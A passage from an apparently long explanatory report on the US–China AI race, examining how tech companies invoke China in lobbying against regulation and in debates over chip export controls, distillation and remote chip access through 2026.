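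But Beijing wanted its own chips long before the American controls of 2022. Anthropic points out that the Made in China 2025 strategy and the national chip fund were years old by then. The controls probably made this policy more urgent. Its goal is self-reliance, which is different from racing to AGI, although the chips would be useful for both.

Official thinking about takeoff may also be changing. In mid-November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in an outlet this authoritative. The article may express only the journal's own view. Even if the leadership shares it, a government that fears an intelligence explosion could either try to reach one first or seek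 a way to hold everyone back.

If Beijing began racing to AGI, it might lift its limits on foreign chips, take over companies' data centres, order labs to stop publishing their models or exempt frontier labs from rules that slow them down. It might also give AGI a date and a budget, which would matter more than another mention in a plan because Chinese officials' careers can depend on meeting targets. Blaming American policy for the change would also require the timing to fit and Chinese officials to cite American AGI projects as their reason. The *Study Times* article comes closest so far, but it was about chips.

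## How companies use the China argument against regulation

The China argument is that a government must adopt or reject some policy because China would otherwise win the AI race. American technology companies were using it against regulation by 2018, years before ChatGPT. It does not depend on Beijing actually racing to AGI. Samm Sacks of New America told Transformer it was an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

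### Four premises

People who use the argument usually compress it into a sentence. Spelled out, it has four premises:

1. China is racing the United States to build the most capable AI.
2. The proposed rule would slow American labs down.
3. The delay would be large compared with the American lead.
4. Losing the lead would be worse than the harm the rule would prevent.

There is little evidence that the Chinese state is racing to AGI, but the companies' argument doesn't depend on that. It works if Chinese labs are close behind and willing to overtake, and if regulation would slow American labs but not Chinese ones. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a defence think tank, argues that Americans would more or less obey international limits on AI while the Communist Party would make sure that China did not, and compares this to Germany under the Versailles treaty. Beijing regulates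 its AI companies, but it is not known to have stopped a lab from training a more capable model. The think tank may therefore be right about limits on training, which matter most to the labs.

Whether a rule slows companies down depends on the rule. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that countries must give up safety rules to win the AI race. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, argues that clear rules often speed companies up by reducing legal uncertainty, and he credits environmental standards with creating the electric carmakers Tesla and BYD. Cars are a poor guide to AI, where companies lead their rivals by only months. California offers a closer test. Its law SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, makes the largest AI developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and the labs have kept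 releasing models every few months. But SB 53 requires little that the labs were not already doing, so their pace since then doesn't show whether a stricter law would slow them down.

OpenAI and Abiri draw opposite conclusions from the narrow American lead. In its March submission on the AI Action Plan, OpenAI (2025) described the lead as "not wide" and narrowing, and asked for relief from state laws. Abiri reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, and concludes that such a short-lived advantage isn't worth the loss of safety rules. Who is right depends largely on takeoff speed, since a two-month lead could be decisive in a fast takeoff but not in a slow one.

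Much of the American lead in AI comes from having more chips, which a safety-testing rule would not affect. Still, Chinese labs are only months behind despite having far fewer chips.

The last premise is a comparison, and companies rarely give numbers for it. If a rule raises the chance that China takes the lead by two percentage points and lowers the chance of a catastrophe by one, it is worth having if the catastrophe would be more than twice as bad as losing the lead. Abiri thinks the comparison favours regulation even on security grounds, because AI capabilities spread quickly and an adversary would soon have a dangerous model too. People also apply the premise selectively. If losing the lead would be a national disaster, the government should be guarding the labs like weapons plants, yet Rendall and colleagues see nothing so far like the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear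 arms race.

### Three questions about the speaker

Companies supply much of the evidence for these premises, because outsiders seldom know how long a safety test takes or what a rival has in training. So it helps to know how far to trust a company that uses the argument. Three questions help:

- Does the request follow from the premise? A company that fears Chinese spies might ask for help protecting its models. Fear of Chinese spies is no reason for a tax cut.
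- Would the firm ask for the same thing if China vanished? If it would, China is at most an extra reason.
- Does the request cost the firm anything? A company that gives up sales or accepts inspections for the sake of national security is more believable than one that gets what it always wanted.

A company can fail on all three and still be right, because the premises are true or false no matter who states them. Failing means only that the company's statements add little to the evidence.

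### From a sales pitch to a lobbying line

The earliest case concerns funding rather than regulation. *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* (Kanchwala, 2026) summarises a New Yorker article reporting that in 2017 Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI urgently needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep pace. Asked for evidence, he replied, "I've heard things." He made similar claims in several meetings and promised proof that never came. The officials investigated and found no sign of such a project, and one of them later called the claim a "sales pitch".

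The story surfaced nine years after the event, and Altman may have been repeating a rumour he believed. But OpenAI was then a small non-profit that needed much more money than its donors had given it, and in 2019 it took $1 billion from Microsoft. It would have wanted the government's billions whether or not there was a Chinese project. Kanchwala also mentions a proposal at OpenAI to have countries such as China and Russia bid against each other for its technology, which is hard to reconcile with a desperate race against China.

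Mark Zuckerberg used the China argument against regulation in April 2018, when the Senate questioned him about Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. Senator Orrin Hatch asked him what kinds of regulation would not help. Zuckerberg accepted that apps should get special consent for face recognition, but said that American companies still had to be able to innovate or they would "fall behind Chinese competitors", as VentureBeat reported. In a transcript published by Senator Dan Sullivan's office, he called Chinese companies a "real strategic and competitive threat", and Sullivan then asked him about the instinct to regulate or break up companies of Facebook's size. Zuckerberg's notes, which a press photographer had captured, contained a prepared answer, which Quartz's *Zuckerberg's talking points* quotes as "break up strengthens Chinese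 companies".

His point about face recognition follows from the premise, since a company that can collect less data may build a worse product. The point about a break-up follows less clearly, because several smaller American companies might compete harder against Chinese ones than a single large one does. Facebook would have opposed its own break-up even if China had no internet companies.

Other companies and their lobbyists soon used the same argument. The AI Now Institute's *US-China AI Race* (2023) traces its use in competition law, data privacy and public funding for AI. The institute favours stronger regulation of technology companies, but its examples are easy to check. In 2019 Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's second-in-command, said that people worried about the size of American technology companies should realise that Chinese ones "are not going to be broken up". In September 2021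 the trade group CCIA, whose members included Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook, published a white paper arguing that several competition bills endangered national security, partly because limits on mergers would bind American companies but not foreign rivals. Twelve former security officials signed a similar letter, and Politico found that all twelve had ties to organisations funded by or linked to big technology companies.

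The white paper came out at an awkward time, five months after China's market regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion) for abusing its dominant position. The AI Now Institute also points to China's growing body of data protection law, which undercuts the claim that Chinese companies can use personal data as they like. It does not vouch for how well China enforces those laws, and it accepts that the state watches its citizens closely. According to the institute, the Biden administration was not persuaded either, and its July 2021 order on competition rejected the idea that America should tolerate monopolies at home because there are monopolies abroad.

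### SB 1047, OpenAI's wish list and the super PACs

In 2024 opponents used the argument against a serious AI safety bill for the first time. California's SB 1047 would have required companies to test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies, paid for a website that urged Californians to lobby their representatives and warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI", according to Transformer. The bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, and the leading labs had already promised the White House in 2023 that they would test their models before release. Most of the added burden was therefore legal, since a company that broke its promise could end up in court. That risk seems unlikely to give China the lead, though it gave investors an obvious reason to dislike the bill.

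Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, saying it singled out the largest models when smaller ones could be just as dangerous, so the campaign's warnings about China may not have affected his decision. Musk and Amodei both took Chinese competition seriously, but Musk backed the bill and Amodei wrote that the benefits of the amended version probably outweighed its drawbacks.

OpenAI's submission of March 2025 mentioned China more than 30 times by Transformer's count, with at least one mention in every policy proposal. Some of its requests make sense only if there is a foreign rival, such as asking the government to check foreign models for back doors and to share classified intelligence about espionage with the labs. Others are less closely connected to competition with China. OpenAI complained of the 781 AI bills proposed in American states that year, most of which had no chance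 of becoming law. It asked the government to protect companies from state rules on the security of frontier models, citing SB 1047 as an example. In return, companies would cooperate with the federal government on a "purely voluntary and optional basis".

The document's boldest use of the China argument concerned copyright. OpenAI wanted AI training to count as fair use, the American legal doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent. At the time, the New York Times was suing OpenAI for training on its articles. OpenAI wrote that if Chinese developers could use any data they liked while American companies lost fair use, "the race for AI is effectively over". ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2025), a site that follows the copyright disputes, reproduced the passage.

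The premise is plausible, since Chinese labs probably do train on whatever data they can get, but it only supports giving American labs access to the data, not free access. They could buy licences, as OpenAI had already done with several publishers, and licences would have to be extremely expensive to decide a race in which the companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI would also have made the same defence in court if China had no AI industry, and it would lose nothing by winning.

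On 22 May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a bill that included a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. According to Abiri, supporters warned that without the ban America would lose the AI race to China. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The China argument did not win over the many senators who objected to losing state laws on other subjects, such as protecting children online.

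The companies then turned to elections. In August 2025 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections but can't coordinate with candidates). It raised over $100 million to support candidates who share its "pro-AI agenda" and to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority", Transformer reported. That phrase doesn't distinguish rules that would delay the labs by a year from rules that would delay them by an afternoon. The donors are spending their own money, but to get rules they prefer, as any lobbyist does. Meta meanwhile funded the American Edge Project, whose advertisements urged Americans to protect their country's competitive edge and whose chief executive warned that a "patchwork" of state laws would help China.

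### The order that Trump postponed

In May 2026 the China argument reached Trump within hours of a decision on an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. On Wednesday 20 May the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch him sign it the next afternoon. It called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some of the guests were already in the air (Frazier and Rozenshtein 2026, *AI Governance by Phone Call*).

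The draft was mild, and most of it directed the government to improve its own defences. Developers could volunteer to show the government their most capable models up to 90 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, so that officials could find security flaws in time to fix them. The draft expressly ruled out compulsory licensing.

Reporters broadly agree on who called Trump but disagree on how much the calls mattered. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg, Musk and David Sacks spoke with him between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. Fortune (2026) credited Sacks, who had left his White House post in late March, with a successful last-minute campaign. Unnamed people told Semafor that the three men had persuaded the White House to drop the order, and that OpenAI had supported the order. PYMNTS reported that Musk publicly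 disputed having pressed the White House to drop it.

Trump gave China as his reason for not signing the order. He told reporters that America was leading China and everybody else, and that he didn't want to do anything to "get in the way of that lead". But a person familiar with the decision told Axios that the main reason was that Trump "just hates regulation". Both could be true. Sacks reportedly objected to what the order might lead to, arguing that a voluntary system could harden into a licensing regime, slow American labs and give China the lead. That worry has some basis. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who wanted Trump to sign, accept that voluntary schemes can become templates for compulsory ones and that 90 days is a real burden on a lab that takes part.

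How much a pre-release review would hurt a lab depends on what the race is for. The review delays sales but not training. If a lab finishes a model every four months and always waits 90 days to release it, each release comes three months later, but the delays don't add up because the lab trains the next model in the meantime. The wait would use up a three-month lead in the market, or a quarter of a twelve-month one. The lab could still use the new model for its own research from the start, so the lead that matters to anyone who expects recursive self-improvement would hardly change. Release dates matter much more to Sacks, who defines winning as a world running on American technology. But by that definition the harm is lost customers, which is a weaker reason to skip a security check than the "potentially existential" race that Fortune says he sees.

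On 2 June, twelve days after the cancelled ceremony, Trump signed a nearly identical order. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) compares the two texts and finds that the review period shrank from 90 days to 30. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) keeps the ban on compulsory licensing. If the phone calls caused the changes, the labs gained only two months per model. Later that month the Commerce Department cut foreign users off from Anthropic's newest models, which held back an American lab far more than either version of the order would have.

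OpenAI's position had changed by then. In 2025 it asked for protection from state laws, but in May 2026, according to Semafor, it backed the order and, with the White House's permission, was pressing states to pass their own AI rules. Supporting a review of its own models had a downside for OpenAI, so its support is better evidence than its copyright plea was. OpenAI may also have judged that a large company can cope with rules that smaller competitors would struggle to meet.

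### What the record can prove about influence

*When the Chips Are Down* (April 2026), by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lu, Snell and Hashim, is the fullest attempt to trace the argument through American policy. It follows the technology industry's use of the China race story from its beginnings in 2017 and examines what companies were asking for when they told it. A version that one of the four wrote for Transformer, which Hashim edits, draws on advertisements, testimony to Congress, submissions to government, political donations, officials' previous jobs and press reports.

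Different companies have used the China argument at different times, and it has supported very different policies. Defence contractors used it to ask for more military spending on AI. The chief executive of Scale AI, Alexandr Wang, told members of the House Armed Services Committee that China was outspending America on AI three to one, and after Trump's inauguration he took out a full-page newspaper advertisement saying that America must win "the AI War". Between 2021 and 2024 the Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million to $1.8 billion. Biden's officials used the argument to justify limits on chip sales to China, and Trump's used it to justify deregulation and wider exports of American technology. Since the same argument was used for opposing policies, it can't by itself explain why each administration chose the ones it did.

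This kind of evidence can prove what a company said, when it said it and what it stood to gain. It can also show that a submission reached the right office or that a former executive now works there, but it can't show that officials would have decided differently if nobody had mentioned China. The Pentagon had its own reasons to want AI, including the heavy use of drones in the war in Ukraine. Trump appointed people who already shared the industry's dislike of regulation, so they may have agreed with it without any lobbying.

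Selection is also a problem, because companies invoke China so habitually in Washington that examples are easy to find. Measuring how well the argument works would require comparing these cases with similar requests that did not mention China, and counting failures as carefully as successes. The failures include Altman's request in 2017 and the proposed ban on state laws, which the Senate rejected. Even the May 2026 episode, where the calls, the decision and the two drafts are all on record, does not settle the question, because Trump may have wanted an excuse to postpone an order he disliked.

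Proving influence would take a different sort of evidence, such as an official's notes showing that a warning about China changed their mind, or drafts that changed straight after a particular meeting. Some of the pressure also favors regulation. Days before the cancelled signing, Steve Bannon, a former Trump strategist who is very hostile to China, joined more than 60 allies of the president in asking for mandatory tests of advanced models, according to Frazier and Rozenshtein.

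### When the company means it

None of this shows that the companies are lying, since they can benefit from the argument and still believe it. A lab that expects a fast takeoff has more reason than most to fear a Chinese victory.

In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, an essay arguing that the survival of the free world depended on reaching AGI before China and that America should spend a trillion dollars on computing infrastructure and energy. Shortly afterwards he started a hedge fund, named after the essay, which invests mostly in energy companies, chips and data centres and now reportedly manages over $1.5 billion. He makes money if people follow his advice, but somebody who believed his forecast would also be likely to bet on it, and investors would presumably not have given him money if they thought he was bluffing.

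A company's sincerity about China is easier to judge from all the policies it asks for than from any one statement. Someone who expects AI to improve itself within a few years should fear both a Chinese victory and losing control of the technology. They might oppose a particular rule as badly designed or too slow, but they should want some rules, especially ones that guard against theft or disaster without shrinking the US lead much. Amodei's qualified support for SB 1047 and OpenAI's reported support for the May 2026 order both fit this pattern. It is harder to explain by beliefs alone why a company would predict superintelligence to its investors but oppose every safety rule because of China.

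## How companies use the China argument over chip exports

Technology companies that invoked China in debates over regulation mostly wanted fewer rules, but they disagree about chip exports. Anthropic says America will lose its lead unless it keeps more chips out of China, while Nvidia says America wins when the rest of the world builds its AI on American chips.

### Two ways to win

In its May 2026 paper on competition with China, Anthropic wrote that the United States and its allies might "lock in a 12-24 month lead" if they acted quickly. It wanted them to stop chip smuggling, Chinese use of American chips in foreign data centres, and sales of chipmaking equipment that the current rules fail to block. It also wanted more exports of American AI to other countries and action against distillation.

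Anthropic bases its argument on compute because more chips allow more experiments, and it expects the resulting advantage to grow faster as AI takes over more of the research. It cites an estimate that, with stronger export restrictions, America would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector.

Nvidia's chief executive starts from the same premise. "America must win the global AI competition," he told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). But his first principle was that the world's AI infrastructure should run on American technology, and his second was that America should get the most advanced chips first, and more of them than any other country. He did not ask for permission to sell to China, perhaps because the senators had summoned him to discuss smuggling. He was more direct in 2025, when, according to Phenomenal World's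 *Great Power Antinomies* (2025), he persuaded Trump that it was better for China to depend on American-designed chips than to do without them.

### Why takeoff speed matters

Amodei made the case for denying chips to China in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published in January 2025, a few days after DeepSeek released R1. He predicted that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would need millions of chips and would probably arrive in 2026 or 2027. Several American companies would certainly have that many chips. If China had them too, both countries would have such AI, and China might pull ahead by putting more of its talent and money into military uses. Otherwise, only the United States and its allies would have it for a while, and they might make their lead last because AI can help build better AI.

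The usual reply is that a ban creates customers for Huawei, which then catches up. Amodei accepted most of this when ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on Chinese technology, interviewed him soon afterwards. He said China would probably catch up in chips over 10 to 15 years. But he expected the critical period to come in 2026 or 2027, or by 2030 at the latest, so he called a date 15 years away "almost irrelevant".

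For someone who expects slow change, those 15 years are most of the contest. A country that sells the chips earns money for research, and its customers write their software for its hardware. Cutting off those customers gives up both advantages for a short delay.

Whether a chip ban is worthwhile depends on p, the probability of a fast takeoff. In the earlier worked example, the made-up payoffs for finishing first and second were 100 and 0 in a fast takeoff, and 60 and 40 in a slow one. Suppose that denying China American chips for two years would raise America's chance of finishing first from 60% to 80%. That is worth 20 points in a fast takeoff and 4 in a slow one. In a slow takeoff the ban also loses America 8 points, because Huawei takes Nvidia's customers. In a fast one that loss is roughly zero, since the contest ends before Huawei is ready. The ban is therefore worth 20p − 4(1 − p),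 or 24p − 4, which is positive when p is above one in six. A lab that puts p at 0.8 would value the ban at 15.2 points, while an official who puts it at 0.1 would value it at −1.6.

Timing matters as well as speed. If takeoff is fast but starts in 2040, a ban in the 2020s may only have given Huawei time to prepare. Amodei's dates have already moved a little. In January 2026 he thought powerful AI could arrive within one to two years (Fortune, 2026), and Anthropic's May paper is about the world in 2028.

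Amodei also wants a lead so that labs have time to be careful. He told ChinaTalk that people who oppose safety laws because China would jump ahead are "absolutely correct", and he proposed widening the gap by holding China back. With a two-year lead, he argued, America could spend six months making its systems safe and still be in front. He was using the China argument to support regulation, with export controls as the condition that makes it feasible.

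There are two strong objections. First, a government that fears losing for good may do something drastic. Triolo argued in The Cairo Review that if Beijing believed American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan, where the best chips are made, when it otherwise would not have. A faster expected takeoff gives Beijing more reason to act early, so it makes controls more dangerous as well as more valuable. Second, the American labs might spend the extra time racing each other, since export controls don't require them to use it for safety.

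A person can also want export controls without any view on takeoff, because chips help with weapons design and surveillance whether or not AI ever improves itself.

### The October 2022 controls

The first broad controls came in October 2022, when the Biden administration limited sales of advanced chips and chipmaking machines to China. Triolo traces them to two ideas. The first was governing AI through compute, which researchers worried about AI safety had proposed because chips are easier to count than software. Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, co-wrote a 2018 report on the misuse of AI that discussed the role of compute. The second idea was that America could hold back a rival by controlling "choke points" in supply chains. This appealed to Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, who said in September 2022 that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible"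 in certain technologies, including advanced chips.

These people do have ties to one another. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, was a major donor to CSET, the Georgetown University centre that promoted the choke-point approach. According to Triolo, former CSET staff in the White House and the Commerce Department drove the policy and strongly influenced Sullivan. One of them, Tarun Chhabra, later went to work for Anthropic. Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, also invested early in Anthropic.

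Anthropic's connections don't prove that it used them to get the controls it wanted. In October 2022 the company was less than two years old and had no product on sale, so it had few customers to protect from Chinese rivals. The first Trump administration had already declared China's economic rise a military threat in 2017 and moved against Huawei. Commerce officials justified the 2022 rules by citing Chinese military modernisation and human rights abuses, concerns they would have had without a foundation's influence. Triolo, who advises companies on Chinese technology policy, replies that the leading Chinese AI developers are civilian and have little to do with the army, a claim Anthropic disputes.

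Senior Biden officials' reported belief that AGI was coming soon may explain why the administration kept tightening the chip controls, but it can't explain why the controls began. The first controls came nearly two months before ChatGPT, and the reports describe what officials believed after its release. The think-tank staff who did the early work may have held this belief earlier.

Nvidia responded by designing chips that the rules still allowed. The 2022 limits applied to chips that combined high computing power with fast connections to other chips. Nvidia slowed the connections and sold the resulting chip in China as the H800. Amodei told ChinaTalk that engineers soon found ways to train models despite the slower connections. Washington banned the H800 in October 2023. Nvidia then made the H20, which is poor at training models but good at running them.

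### The turn to selling

Running a model became more important when labs began to train models to reason at length before answering. In early 2025 Amodei asked for a ban on the H20, and the Trump administration imposed one that April. It reversed the decision in July after Huang lobbied Trump in person. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on television that America wanted to sell Chinese developers enough to get them "addicted" to its technology. Former officials from Trump's first term wrote to him calling the sales a strategic mistake.

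Phenomenal World notes that the industry changed its position quickly. When the administration asked for advice on AI policy in March 2025, no big technology company dared to suggest that China should get leading American chips. By September, the head of AMD, Nvidia's main American competitor, briefly conceded that the most advanced chips should stay under export controls, but stressed the chance to spread American technology.

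The H200 came next. It is much better than the H20 and can train large models. Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell it to approved Chinese customers and that the government would take 25% of the sales. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, made the formal change in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The bureau had presumed that it would refuse such sales, but from January 2026 it judged them case by case.

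In an interview in Davos that month, Amodei called the decision "crazy" and "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026).

The H200 decision fits the idea that beliefs about takeoff shape chip policy. David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, who had both dismissed talk of imminent AGI, were then in the White House, and Sacks defined winning as a world running on American technology. An administration with those views should see little harm in selling a good but not quite leading chip. But the government would also get a share of the proceeds, Trump wanted a trade deal with Beijing, and he liked Huang. Any of these could have led a president with no opinion on takeoff to make the same decision.

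### Distillation

American labs say that Chinese competitors also get round the chip shortage by distilling American models, which means training on their answers. Distillation saves a developer the cost of data and methods that the first lab has already paid for. Anthropic calls the Chinese campaigns "systematic industrial espionage", and OpenAI and Google have condemned them too.

On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale, The Next Web reported that month in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Four months earlier Anthropic had asked the government to punish distillation, state in law that it is illegal, and let labs share evidence with one another and with officials. The labs probably supplied much of the agencies' evidence, because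 they can see which accounts send suspicious queries. That gives them unusual influence over what the government knows, though it doesn't make the evidence false.

How much distillation matters is less clear. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters report from November, cited one American official who saw it as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, and two people familiar with Chinese developers who called it one factor among several. In talks in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique, and labs do routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones.

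Distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, keeps a lab close behind but can't by itself put it ahead. That should reassure someone who thinks only getting there first matters. But Anthropic also says Chinese labs use American models as research assistants, which would speed up their own discoveries. It adds that chip controls limit distillation too, because training on the answers still takes a good deal of compute.

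### Renting chips abroad

For years, the controls covered the sale of chips but not their remote use. A Chinese lab could rent time on Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre and train a model there without importing any chips. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their flagship models this way.

Washington closed this gap in two steps. On 31 May 2026 the Commerce Department confirmed that sellers need a licence to send advanced chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary anywhere in the world, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). The rule that took effect on 19 November also covers data centres owned by others. It requires a licence when the seller knows the chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that provides "significant" compute to Chinese-headquartered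 companies.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the licensing threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, the government's measure of a chip's computing power. That is about 760 H200 chips, so any cluster large enough to train a frontier model would exceed it. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above this level have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but it mostly exempts buyers headquartered in the United States, which gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones.

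In early 2025, Amodei told ChinaTalk that renting out chips worried him less than selling them because the owner can cut off access at once, though he thought somebody would have to stop the practice eventually. By May 2026, Anthropic was listing rentals among the main loopholes.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as a way to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions. The government did not cite takeoff or AGI as its reason. The document also states that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, which is an odd thing for a Commerce Department bureau to announce about its own regulation.

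The Megaspeed scandal explains the wording better. Investigators suspect the Singapore company, which rents computing power to Chinese firms, of diverting Nvidia chips to China. In the week before the rule appeared, Huang resigned after scrutiny of his undisclosed relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused Commerce of acting too slowly against the company. ABC News reported in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) that Trump suggested Lutnick might have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing. If so, the government had been holding back its own controls to preserve good relations with China.

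Triolo argued in 2025 that the military case for such limits is weak, since no government would let its army run sensitive work on foreign-owned computers. The case is stronger if the concern is that a Chinese company could train a frontier model abroad and bring it home.

### The defence bill

In July 2026 Congress began adding three export-control measures to the annual defence bill, and Beijing denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress a say over sales of advanced chips to China, the Chip Security Act would require trackers on some chips, and the MATCH Act would press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to copy American limits on chipmaking tools.

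Nvidia and AMD lobbied the administration in September to remove or weaken these provisions, according to *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026). The scandal made that harder. At the December hearing, Huang admitted, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of spending years boosting his company's profits at the expense of national security (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

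The same day, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, gave the last approval the three measures needed to go into the bill, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. An 18-month delay would matter a lot in a fast takeoff that starts soon but very little over a 15-year contest, though Congress could extend it. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), the head of an AI safety advocacy group put the chance that at least a couple of the measures pass at up to 65%.

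Much of what Washington did or considered after May resembles Anthropic's list of requests. In every case something else was pushing the same way.

| Anthropic's request, May 2026 | What followed | Other likely causes |
|---|---|---|
| Stop Chinese labs using chips in foreign data centres | The November rule | The House had passed a similar bill, and the Megaspeed scandal had just broken |
| Crack down on smuggling | Proposed trackers on chips | Prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion of servers |
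| Tighten limits on chipmaking tools | Proposed pressure on allies | American toolmakers dislike losing sales to Dutch and Japanese rivals |
| Act against distillation | The September advisory | The White House had already issued a memo, and OpenAI and Google had complained |

Nvidia has the clearer single success, the H20 reversal of July 2025, because reporters traced it to Huang's own lobbying. The company also kept its access to the administration. Mollman and Feldman write that Trump called Huang twice during the 11 days he was out of his job, and that Vance offered to have officials reassure Nvidia's board about his return. But the administration issued the November rule during those 11 days, so good relations with the president did not protect the company from a scandal.

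### Who gains

Chip export controls hold back DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, which sell cheaper models than Anthropic's. The controls may also leave more chips for American labs when chips are scarce. Anthropic would want protection from distillation even if China had no AI industry, since an American company that copied its models would take customers from it too.

Still, Anthropic's request for chip controls follows from its stated beliefs, and it would make no sense without a foreign rival. The company has also acted against its own financial interests. Semafor's *Anthropic* (2026) pointed out that Nvidia was already a major investor in Anthropic when Amodei attacked the H200 sales. Anthropic also stopped serving Chinese-controlled companies in 2025, which it says cost it several hundred million dollars in revenue. A company that only wanted to weaken its competitors would probably have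 been quieter about a shareholder's sales and kept those customers.

Amodei is harder to defend on consistency. Triolo points out that in 2017 Amodei warned that a US–China race could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes". He now says a wide lead prevents that kind of race. This view is coherent, but it also suits a leading American lab.

Nvidia does worse on the same questions. It would want to sell to China whether or not China were a rival, and it gives up nothing by asking. Its argument also fits poorly with Huang's own premise that America must win. If that is so, it matters what Chinese customers do with the chips, and their dependence on Nvidia is useful only if they might one day be cut off, which is the policy Nvidia opposes. Huang did tell the senators that Nvidia had created a chief compliance officer post, set up a board committee on export controls and deployed software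 to detect smuggling, but by then Congress was already investigating the company.

None of this settles who is right about the chips themselves.

### Do the controls slow Chinese labs?

Chinese labs behave as though export controls slow them down. They smuggle chips and rent them abroad, at extra expense. According to Anthropic, executives at several of the labs name the shortage of compute as their main constraint and blame export controls for it. The Business Times reported in November, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses access to Nvidia chips abroad. If other Chinese labs lost six months in the same way, an American lead of 6 to 12 months would grow to 12 to 18, about the lead Anthropic wants. The labs have some reason to exaggerate, though, because complaining may help loosen the rules.

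Smuggling weakens the controls but doesn't make them useless. In 2025 Amodei estimated that DeepSeek's 50,000 or so chips cost about $1 billion, and argued that smugglers could hide $1 billion of trade but not $100 billion. The Supermicro case involves $2.5 billion in a single alleged scheme. At the same price per chip, that would buy 125,000 chips, still far short of the millions he thought decisive.

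Evidence also suggests that the controls pushed Chinese developers to adapt. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, counted how often developers copied open AI projects on the code-sharing site GitHub to work on them. Around major American policy announcements, weekly copies per project rose by 0.143 for those associated with China and by 0.012 for American ones. After October 2022, Chinese researchers also shifted towards methods that need less compute, such as compressing models.

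The difference between the two countries is one extra copy per project every seven or eight weeks, and copying a project is very different from training a better model. Chinese policy already favoured open-source software before the controls, so some of the shift might have happened without them. Jin and colleagues claim only an association. Amodei denies that scarcity made DeepSeek inventive, arguing that in early 2025 the company had perhaps a third to a half as many chips as the big American labs.

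None of these measures include the harm the controls cause. Triolo estimates the damage to chip companies and their suppliers at hundreds of billions of dollars, and China retaliated by restricting exports of rare earths, which American manufacturers need for motors and weapons.

Nvidia's alternative has been tried only briefly. After Lutnick's remark about addiction, Chinese officials told companies not to buy the H20, and Beijing later limited imports of the H200 too. Beijing was willing to slow its own labs to avoid the dependence that American chip sales were supposed to create.

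## The 2026 dispute over slowing down: what the labs asked for and how Washington and Beijing answered

Until the summer of 2026, American companies that talked to the government about China mostly wanted fewer rules for themselves or more limits on Chinese labs. Then people at several leading labs asked for help slowing down.

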